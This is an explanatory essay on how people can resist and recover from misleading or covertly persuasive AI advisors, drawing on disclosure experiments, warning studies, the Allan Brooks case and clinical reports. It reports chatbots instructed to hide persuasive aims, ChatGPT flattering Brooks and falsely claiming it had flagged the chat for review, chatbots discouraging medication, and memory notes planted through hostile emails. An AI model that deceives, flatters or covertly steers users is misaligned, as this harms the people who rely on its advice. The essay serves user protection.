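
Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people. In the last week of July, they had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

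One group saw no label. Before the conversation, a second group saw a card for at least ten seconds saying that they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. A third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of people said so afterwards. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group also remembered seeing a label.

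The fuller disclosure made people look harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and feel colder towards it, though not angrier. It also lowered their opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot and increased their support for penalties against it. Sponsors therefore have good reason not to disclose voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be compulsory and open to audit, because a sponsor could also mislead people about its purpose.

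Disclosure suits a provider or sponsor that the law can reach. A fraudster who hijacks an assistant will not file a disclosure, and the developer of a misaligned assistant may not know what to disclose.

A more general warning may help with these cases. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them also cut political persuasion by about half. Whoever gives this warning doesn't need to know the hidden aim and doesn't have to be the provider. The warning had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI overall.

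People who are less easily persuaded do not necessarily judge better, though. The British chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and some of its points may have been good reasons to support a policy. Neither experiment tested whether people could still be persuaded when they should be.

### Why a "Sponsored" label did less

In earlier experiments, a "Sponsored" label with an advance warning barely reduced sales of promoted books, and stating a bank's interest did not weaken its chatbot's influence. The disclosure in the British experiment had a larger effect, but the difference is smaller than it looks. In the bookshop run by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 34 percentage points. The label and warning removed about a sixth of that increase, though the margin of error allows for up to about a third. The British disclosure removed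 about half of the chatbot's influence, with a margin of error from about a third to 70%.

The difference may arise because "Sponsored" describes the product, whereas the British card described what the chatbot would try to do to the reader. Salvi and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. After they explained the whole experiment, people who had seen the labels gave up their books about as often as people who had not, which suggests that the labels had not fully informed them. The chatbots also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

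This can't be the whole explanation, because those shoppers had also read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books, a warning at least as specific as the general one that worked in politics.

A better explanation is that people resist more easily when they already have a view of their own. In the British experiment and the DISARM trial, everyone had already rated the policy or statement, so a person who distrusted the chatbot could stay near her first rating. A shopper with thousands of books to choose from had no earlier choice to keep and still needed the chatbot's help. An investor who distrusted the bank's chatbot still had to pick a fund, and she didn't know which one the bank wanted her to buy.

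The stakes may have mattered too. Readers had little to lose by choosing a sponsored novel, whereas DISARM told people how the hidden aim might harm them. Ratings are also easier to change than choices. These experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed. A cleaner test would ask people to choose a fund before they talk to the chatbot, then tell only some of them which fund it has instructions to promote.

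If the second explanation is right, a disclosure would protect the woman best on subjects where she already has an opinion. It would protect her less on her pension if she has never thought about it.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments with a total of 616 people. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an imaginary disease from the colour of most of the cells in a tissue sample. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about 10, all of the same type, with the two colours fairly evenly balanced. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

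The table shows how often people misclassified samples of the type that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate.

| Experiment and group | Errors while the AI advised | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| First, no information | 29% | 19% |
| First, told that 80% of the advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| First, told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
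| Second, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third, no AI at all | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the advice was wrong did better than people who read nothing about accuracy, though the difference was reliable only in the later part of the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the error rate is better than emphasising the success rate. This is plausible, but results did not differ reliably between the two wordings.

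The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment. In the third, it made hardly any difference while the AI was advising, but it may have helped people recover afterwards. Once the AI was off, AI users who had not read the warning made reliably more errors than people who had never had the AI, while those who had read it did not. But the direct comparison between AI users with and without the warning was inconclusive.

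Most participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 85% of those who had read the warning and 81% of those who had not said they had noticed errors. Both groups estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. They needed to know which advice was wrong, and a general warning doesn't identify it. The same problem arises with an assistant that steers its user only on pensions, because a user who knows that it is sometimes wrong still won't know to be careful about pensions.

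Repeated warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Each of these trials lasted a single session, but someone who consults an assistant every day would see the same warning thousands of times.

### Good advice refused

A warning is useful only if it makes people reject more bad advice without making them reject too much good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both effects in an early experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and then answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer implied instead of stated.

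The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Switched to good advice | Switched to bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer, a single sentence reminding people to verify the information, gave the best balance. Highlighting and implied answers reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but apparently also reduced their use of good advice. The drops in the second column could be due to chance, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. On a second task, guessing how many beans were in a jar, the disclaimer did not reliably improve the balance. Implied answers reduced the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%, perhaps because people had to calculate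 what the advice was.

How much this matters depends on how good the advisor is. If we take the figures for the logic questions at face value, highlighting leads to more right decisions only if the advice is good in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. An advisor that knows much more than its user will be right far more often than that. If its advice were good in 89% of disagreements, highlighting would cut the share of right decisions from about 64% to 53%.

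The investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues gives a similar result. Suppose a chatbot promotes the better fund 95% of the time and the worse fund 5% of the time. By their figures, about 85% of investors would choose the better fund. If a blanket warning halved the chatbot's influence in both directions, only about 74% would, because the warning would protect a few people from bad advice but cause many more to ignore good advice. A warning that appeared only when the chatbot promoted the worse fund would raise the share by less than one point, to a little over 85%. It would be worth much more if the rare bad advice concerned a large sum.

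Deep distrust can also keep people from benefiting from honest advice. *When AI Persuades* (2026) compared how much people trusted an AI when its explanations were deceptive and when they were not. People who strongly distrusted AI at the start were hard to deceive, but they trusted it about equally little in both cases.

The DISARM trial did not measure how much good advice people reject because of warnings, since every chatbot in it had a harmful aim and people were right to discount what it said. A trial could measure this by giving some participants flags on an honest advisor.

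### Checks a user can make alone

A user who doubts a recommendation can easily ask for the reasons behind it, but this gives little protection. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean members of workplace pension plans to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. Each then received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise the allocation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice.

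In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, an explanation made people slightly more willing to follow an AI that lacked an important fact. A hostile advisor can explain a bad recommendation as fluently as a good one, so the woman learns little from a plausible reason.

Asking for sources is more useful, if she opens them. She can then check whether a fund's official document lists the fee the assistant quoted. This catches invented facts, but it won't reveal a cheaper fund the assistant left out, and a web page planted by an attacker will support whatever the attacker wants. The neutral comparison table that worked for flights in Maier and colleagues' tests could also leave out the cheaper fund.

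A user could put the question to an unrelated advisor. If the two advisors' faults are independent, both are much less likely to be wrong than one alone. She should repeat her original question and leave out the first advisor's answer. If she only asks whether the fund it recommended is a good choice, the second advisor may approve that fund without considering a better one. If the two disagree, she knows that something needs checking but not which of them is wrong. A hostile advisor can weaken this check by telling her that the offer ends tonight or that other assistants don't understand her situation.

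Users can also decide on their own answer before asking for advice. Bo and colleagues regard this as a safeguard in itself because it makes people think about the question first. But everyone in their experiment did it, so without a comparison group, its effect can't be measured. It is clearly not enough alone, because people who saw the plain advice still switched from their own written answer to bad advice in more than half of the disagreements on the logic questions.

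The South Korean savers also made their own allocation first. After seeing the recommendation, 81% revised it, and almost all of those moved towards the advice, typically by about half the difference. Suppose the woman plans to put 30% of her savings in shares and a hostile advisor recommends 70%. If she moves halfway, she ends up at 50%. If she treats that as her own view and asks again next month, she moves to 60%, and a month later to 65%.

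If she wrote her first decision on paper, she could see this drift. The advisor can't alter the note, so this check is harder to defeat than asking for reasons. The note protects her only if she had some basis for her first decision, so it may not help much with a symptom she doesn't understand.

Reading the assistant's stored memory is a narrower check that could expose a planted note like the one about the finance blog. The settings page is a more reliable place for her to read it than the assistant's own account of what it remembers, because a compromised assistant could leave the note out. An attacker can still disguise a note as an ordinary preference, such as one for a particular bank, and she might not remember whether she ever stated it.

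A clean memory page also doesn't show whether the advisor is influenced by instructions hidden in today's email, a provider's system prompt or habits from training. To protect herself against those, she needs a source the advisor doesn't control, such as the fund's own fee document or a doctor.

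## Evidence on recovery after an advisor has misled someone

Finding out that an advisor was wrong doesn't immediately undo its influence. In experiments, people kept making an AI's mistakes after researchers switched it off. Most people who came out of longer deceptions needed something from outside the conversation to make them start doubting. Nobody appears to have tested a recovery plan on users of a compromised advisor, so the evidence comes from case histories and experiments on related problems.

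### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

The best-documented case is in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation whose reporters had the whole transcript. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He had used chatbots for a couple of years, asking ChatGPT about recipes, his dog and his divorce. He trusted it more and more because it always seemed right, but its answers on those subjects were little evidence of how it would handle mathematics he couldn't check.

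Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He wrote to security agencies and experts at its urging, but the only reply came from a mathematician who asked for proof. ChatGPT told him the silence showed how serious his findings were. His best friend of 20 years came to believe in the discovery too.

The experts' silence eventually led Brooks to seek another opinion from Google's Gemini, which he used in his job. He described the work, and Gemini put the chance that it was true close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that none of it was real. This admission is weak evidence of honesty because Brooks had already changed his mind, and a flattering chatbot would agree with his new view as readily as it had with the old one.

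When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the original conversation and asked for the next reply, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini was not simply the more honest product. The reporters conclude that Gemini had freed Brooks from his false belief because it received the whole story in a single message, without the long build-up. A second chatbot may therefore be of little use to someone who pastes in the old conversation and asks it to continue.

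ChatGPT misled Brooks again after he had caught it. It told him repeatedly that it had flagged their conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no ability to do. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. Most replies were generic, and some offered advice on personalisation settings.

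ChatGPT was flattering Brooks, and there is no sign that anyone was steering it against him. A hostile advisor might have been harder to escape. It could have warned him early that other assistants would dismiss his work, and it would have had no reason to admit misleading him. But Brooks had to give up the belief that he was a genius, which is probably harder than giving up an investment fund.

### What support groups and clinicians report

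Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how Brooks's story helped a man called James, who had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI because he believed it was alive. A few paragraphs into the New York Times article about Brooks, James realised that the same thing had happened to him. His friends had known that he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone, partly because he thought the mission had to stay secret.

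Both men now moderate the Human Line, a support group with about 200 members. Members say they value disagreement and slow replies, which the chatbot never gave them. They also describe shame, which can keep people from telling anyone. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives them a reason to feel less ashamed, because in its mathematical model even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief with a flattering chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, so checking each fact would not always have protected them.

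People can stay attached to a chatbot after they give up the false belief. The people harmed by chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) felt betrayed but still had some affection for the chatbot, and Human Line moderators find that some newcomers still speak of their chatbots with reverence.

It is not clear how many people recover. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts collected by the Human Line. Only 8 described recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about recovery, so most accounts don't show whether the person recovered. About 60% of the accounts from relatives and friends mentioned that the person had lost insight into their condition, compared with 22% of those from the people affected. One would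 expect this difference if the person being misled is often the last to notice, although relatives may also have reported the more severe cases.

Clinicians have published a few detailed cases. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, treated a 19-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot, "Noah", had encouraged him to skip his medication. They told him that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, without arguing about whether Noah was right, and explained how chatbots come to agree with people. They also drew up a plan with him to delete his chat history, disable the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and rely mainly on an in-person support group. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

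*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whom ChatGPT discouraged from taking a prescribed antipsychotic. His hospital care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he improved over several weeks. He later gave a different model the same prompt, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a third patient, a 26-year-old woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She recovered in hospital within about a week, but she went back to heavy chatbot use, relapsed, and was in hospital again three months later.

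None of these cases shows what effect restricting the chatbot had. The first patient switched to long-acting injections at the same time, the second had taken large amounts of psilocybin and other drugs, and the third had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant and lost sleep. All three were also much more ill than someone who has bought the wrong fund on an advisor's recommendation.

### Errors that outlast the advisor

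Psychologists have known for decades that a false claim often continues to influence people after it is corrected. They call this the continued influence effect. In the classic experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one says that the closet was empty. Many readers remember the correction but still blame the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Corrections work better when they supply another cause, such as arson, because readers then have a different way to explain the fire.

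Vicente and Matute (2023) showed in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that people can similarly keep making an AI's mistakes after it is switched off. In the imaginary diagnosis task, which Vicente and Matute later reused to test warnings, an AI always misjudged one type of tissue sample. In one experiment, people misclassified 35% of these samples while the AI advised them and 18% after it was switched off. People who never had the AI got about 5% wrong. In the next experiment, errors fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it, while people who hadn't yet used the AI got 7% wrong.

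The habit also spread to samples that the AI had never judged, including some with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the last experiment, people who had used the AI classified 74% of these evenly split samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 53% for people who had not used it yet. As in the later experiments on warnings, most participants (about 81%) noticed the AI making mistakes.

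These experiments measured persistence over minutes after participants lost the faulty advisor, without telling them which advice had been wrong. They therefore don't show what happens when people learn exactly how an advisor misled them. Vicente and Matute also acknowledge that the effect may have persisted because participants were slow to take back control of the task, not because they had learned the AI's bias.

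Later work, including Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings, has found the effect again, though much of this work comes from the same researchers. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study, led by Vicente, in which medical trainees reproduced an AI's bias when they later worked alone. They were also slightly more accurate on cases the AI had judged correctly, so people can retain what an AI gets right as well as its bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that in other tasks, including judging motion and emotions, people grew more biased the longer they worked with a biased AI and underestimated its influence on them.

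Good corrections can also last. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised conversation with an AI reduced people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, both those people and people who had read a textbook correction were still doing better than those who had had a neutral conversation.

The woman with the savings account therefore needs to know that her assistant was wrong about the fund, why the assistant recommended it, and what the fund's own documents say. Even then, she may not want to change her choice. Most of the book buyers in the earlier experiment didn't want to change theirs after they learned which titles were sponsored.

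### What to do first

No study has tested the following steps as a sequence. Their order is based on reasoning, mostly about which losses grow with delay, and the evidence for individual steps varies. If money has already gone to a fraudster, or if the bad advice concerned a symptom that might be urgent, calling the bank or a doctor comes first.

1. Stop acting on pending advice. This rests on arithmetic. Delaying a $20,000 transfer by a week costs about $15 in lost interest at 4% a year. If there is even a 1% chance that the transfer would lose all the money, going ahead costs $200 on average. Medicines are an exception, because stopping one suddenly can be dangerous, so she should ask a doctor or pharmacist first.

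2. Check through a channel the advisor doesn't control. The cases support this step best. Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded more than 50 times and got nowhere, and one question to another system did what those could not. A phone call to the bank or a visit to the doctor is better still.

3. Save a copy of the conversations, then inspect and clear the assistant's memory. She should also look at any standing instructions and disconnect email, files and other accounts until she knows what happened. If an outsider may have got into her account, she should change the password too. Experiments on planted memories show why clearing them matters, but nobody has measured how often users find the right entry. The copy is useful because Brooks's export let other people work out what had gone wrong.

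4. List the decisions made on the assistant's advice, and revisit the reversible ones first, starting with any whose deadline is close. A fund with a 14-day cancellation period comes before a pension transfer that she can't undo. The list should include things she didn't do, such as seeing a doctor about her chest. The experiments on lingering errors give indirect support for writing everything down, because people are poor judges of which of their opinions came from the AI. She should make each decision again from the beginning, since asking herself whether she still agrees with it would probably bring the old answer back.

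5. Report the fault to the provider through its website or support address, and to the bank or a regulator if money is involved. Telling the chatbot is not a report, as Brooks discovered. His experience also suggests that the provider may be slow to respond, but one user's report can help others. James recognised his own situation only because Brooks had gone public.

### Why clearing the memory cures only some assistants

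If an attacker has planted a note in the assistant's memory, the user can remove the cause by deleting the note. If the cause is the provider's system prompt or the model's training, the user cannot change it, and a new account will have the same prompt and model.

| Who or what is at fault | What clearing memory does | What removes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | Removes planted notes | Also deleting or disconnecting the page, email or file they came from |
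| The provider | Nothing to the steering itself | A change in the provider's instructions or policy, or leaving for another provider |
| Training | May weaken flattery that feeds on old chats | Retraining or withdrawing the model, or moving to a different one |

A hijacked assistant can go wrong again even after its memory is thoroughly cleared. If the email with the hidden instruction is still in the inbox, the assistant may read it again and save the same note. Clearing memory can also help when training is at fault. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the Brooks transcript, told the reporters that a new chat isn't really fresh if the assistant brings in everything from the old ones. But clearing memory doesn't remove the tendency to flatter, which will affect new conversations too.

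A user can look for the cause by asking the same question before and after clearing the assistant's memory. If the strange recommendation disappears, a planted note is a likely explanation, but chatbots vary their answers anyway, so she would need to ask several times. If it stays, the fault may lie with the provider, the training or a web page the assistant is still reading. Neither result would reveal an advisor that misbehaves only on large transfers.

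### Whom to trust next

People misled by an AI advisor may stop trusting any AI. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm fail became too reluctant to use one. In the trial of live warnings, people trusted AI assistants in general less once they learned what theirs had been doing. Some of this distrust is healthy, but someone who gives up honest AI advice will make more mistakes of her own. An honest chatbot, for example, helped many investors avoid the worse of two funds.

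A sensible rule is to distrust everything the cause could affect. A planted note is a reason to distrust one assistant until it is clean. If a provider steered the advice, that is a reason to distrust everything the provider runs, and a fault in training casts doubt on every product built on the same model. The user may have to look up which model a new assistant uses, and some companies don't say. If she can't find out the cause, she can still use an assistant for things she can easily check, such as what a term in a contract means, and get advice on large decisions elsewhere.

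Switching to another company's model is better than using the same model under a different name, but it doesn't guarantee independent advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that language models' forecasting errors followed much the same pattern as those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. The paper attributes this to the models learning from the same news and public debate as the forecasters. For the same reason, a rival company's model could repeat the first model's mistake, and so could a relative asked for a second opinion.

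Recovery is hardest for people who have nobody else to ask. Members of the Human Line regard rebuilding relationships as the main part of recovery, and the clinicians who treated the 19-year-old moved his support to an in-person group for similar reasons. Suddenly losing the assistant can also hurt. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that people who rely on an AI for emotional support may grieve when it stops or gets worse, and that the risk may be greater for someone with delusions about it. Someone this dependent on an assistant may do better to find some human company before giving the assistant up, unless it is doing serious harm in the meantime.

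The human advisor, like a second AI advisor, should also hear the problem before hearing what the assistant said about it. Brooks's best friend followed the discovery day by day through Brooks's excited accounts and ended up sharing the delusion. The woman should show her brother-in-law the fund's documents and ask what he would do before she tells him the assistant's view.
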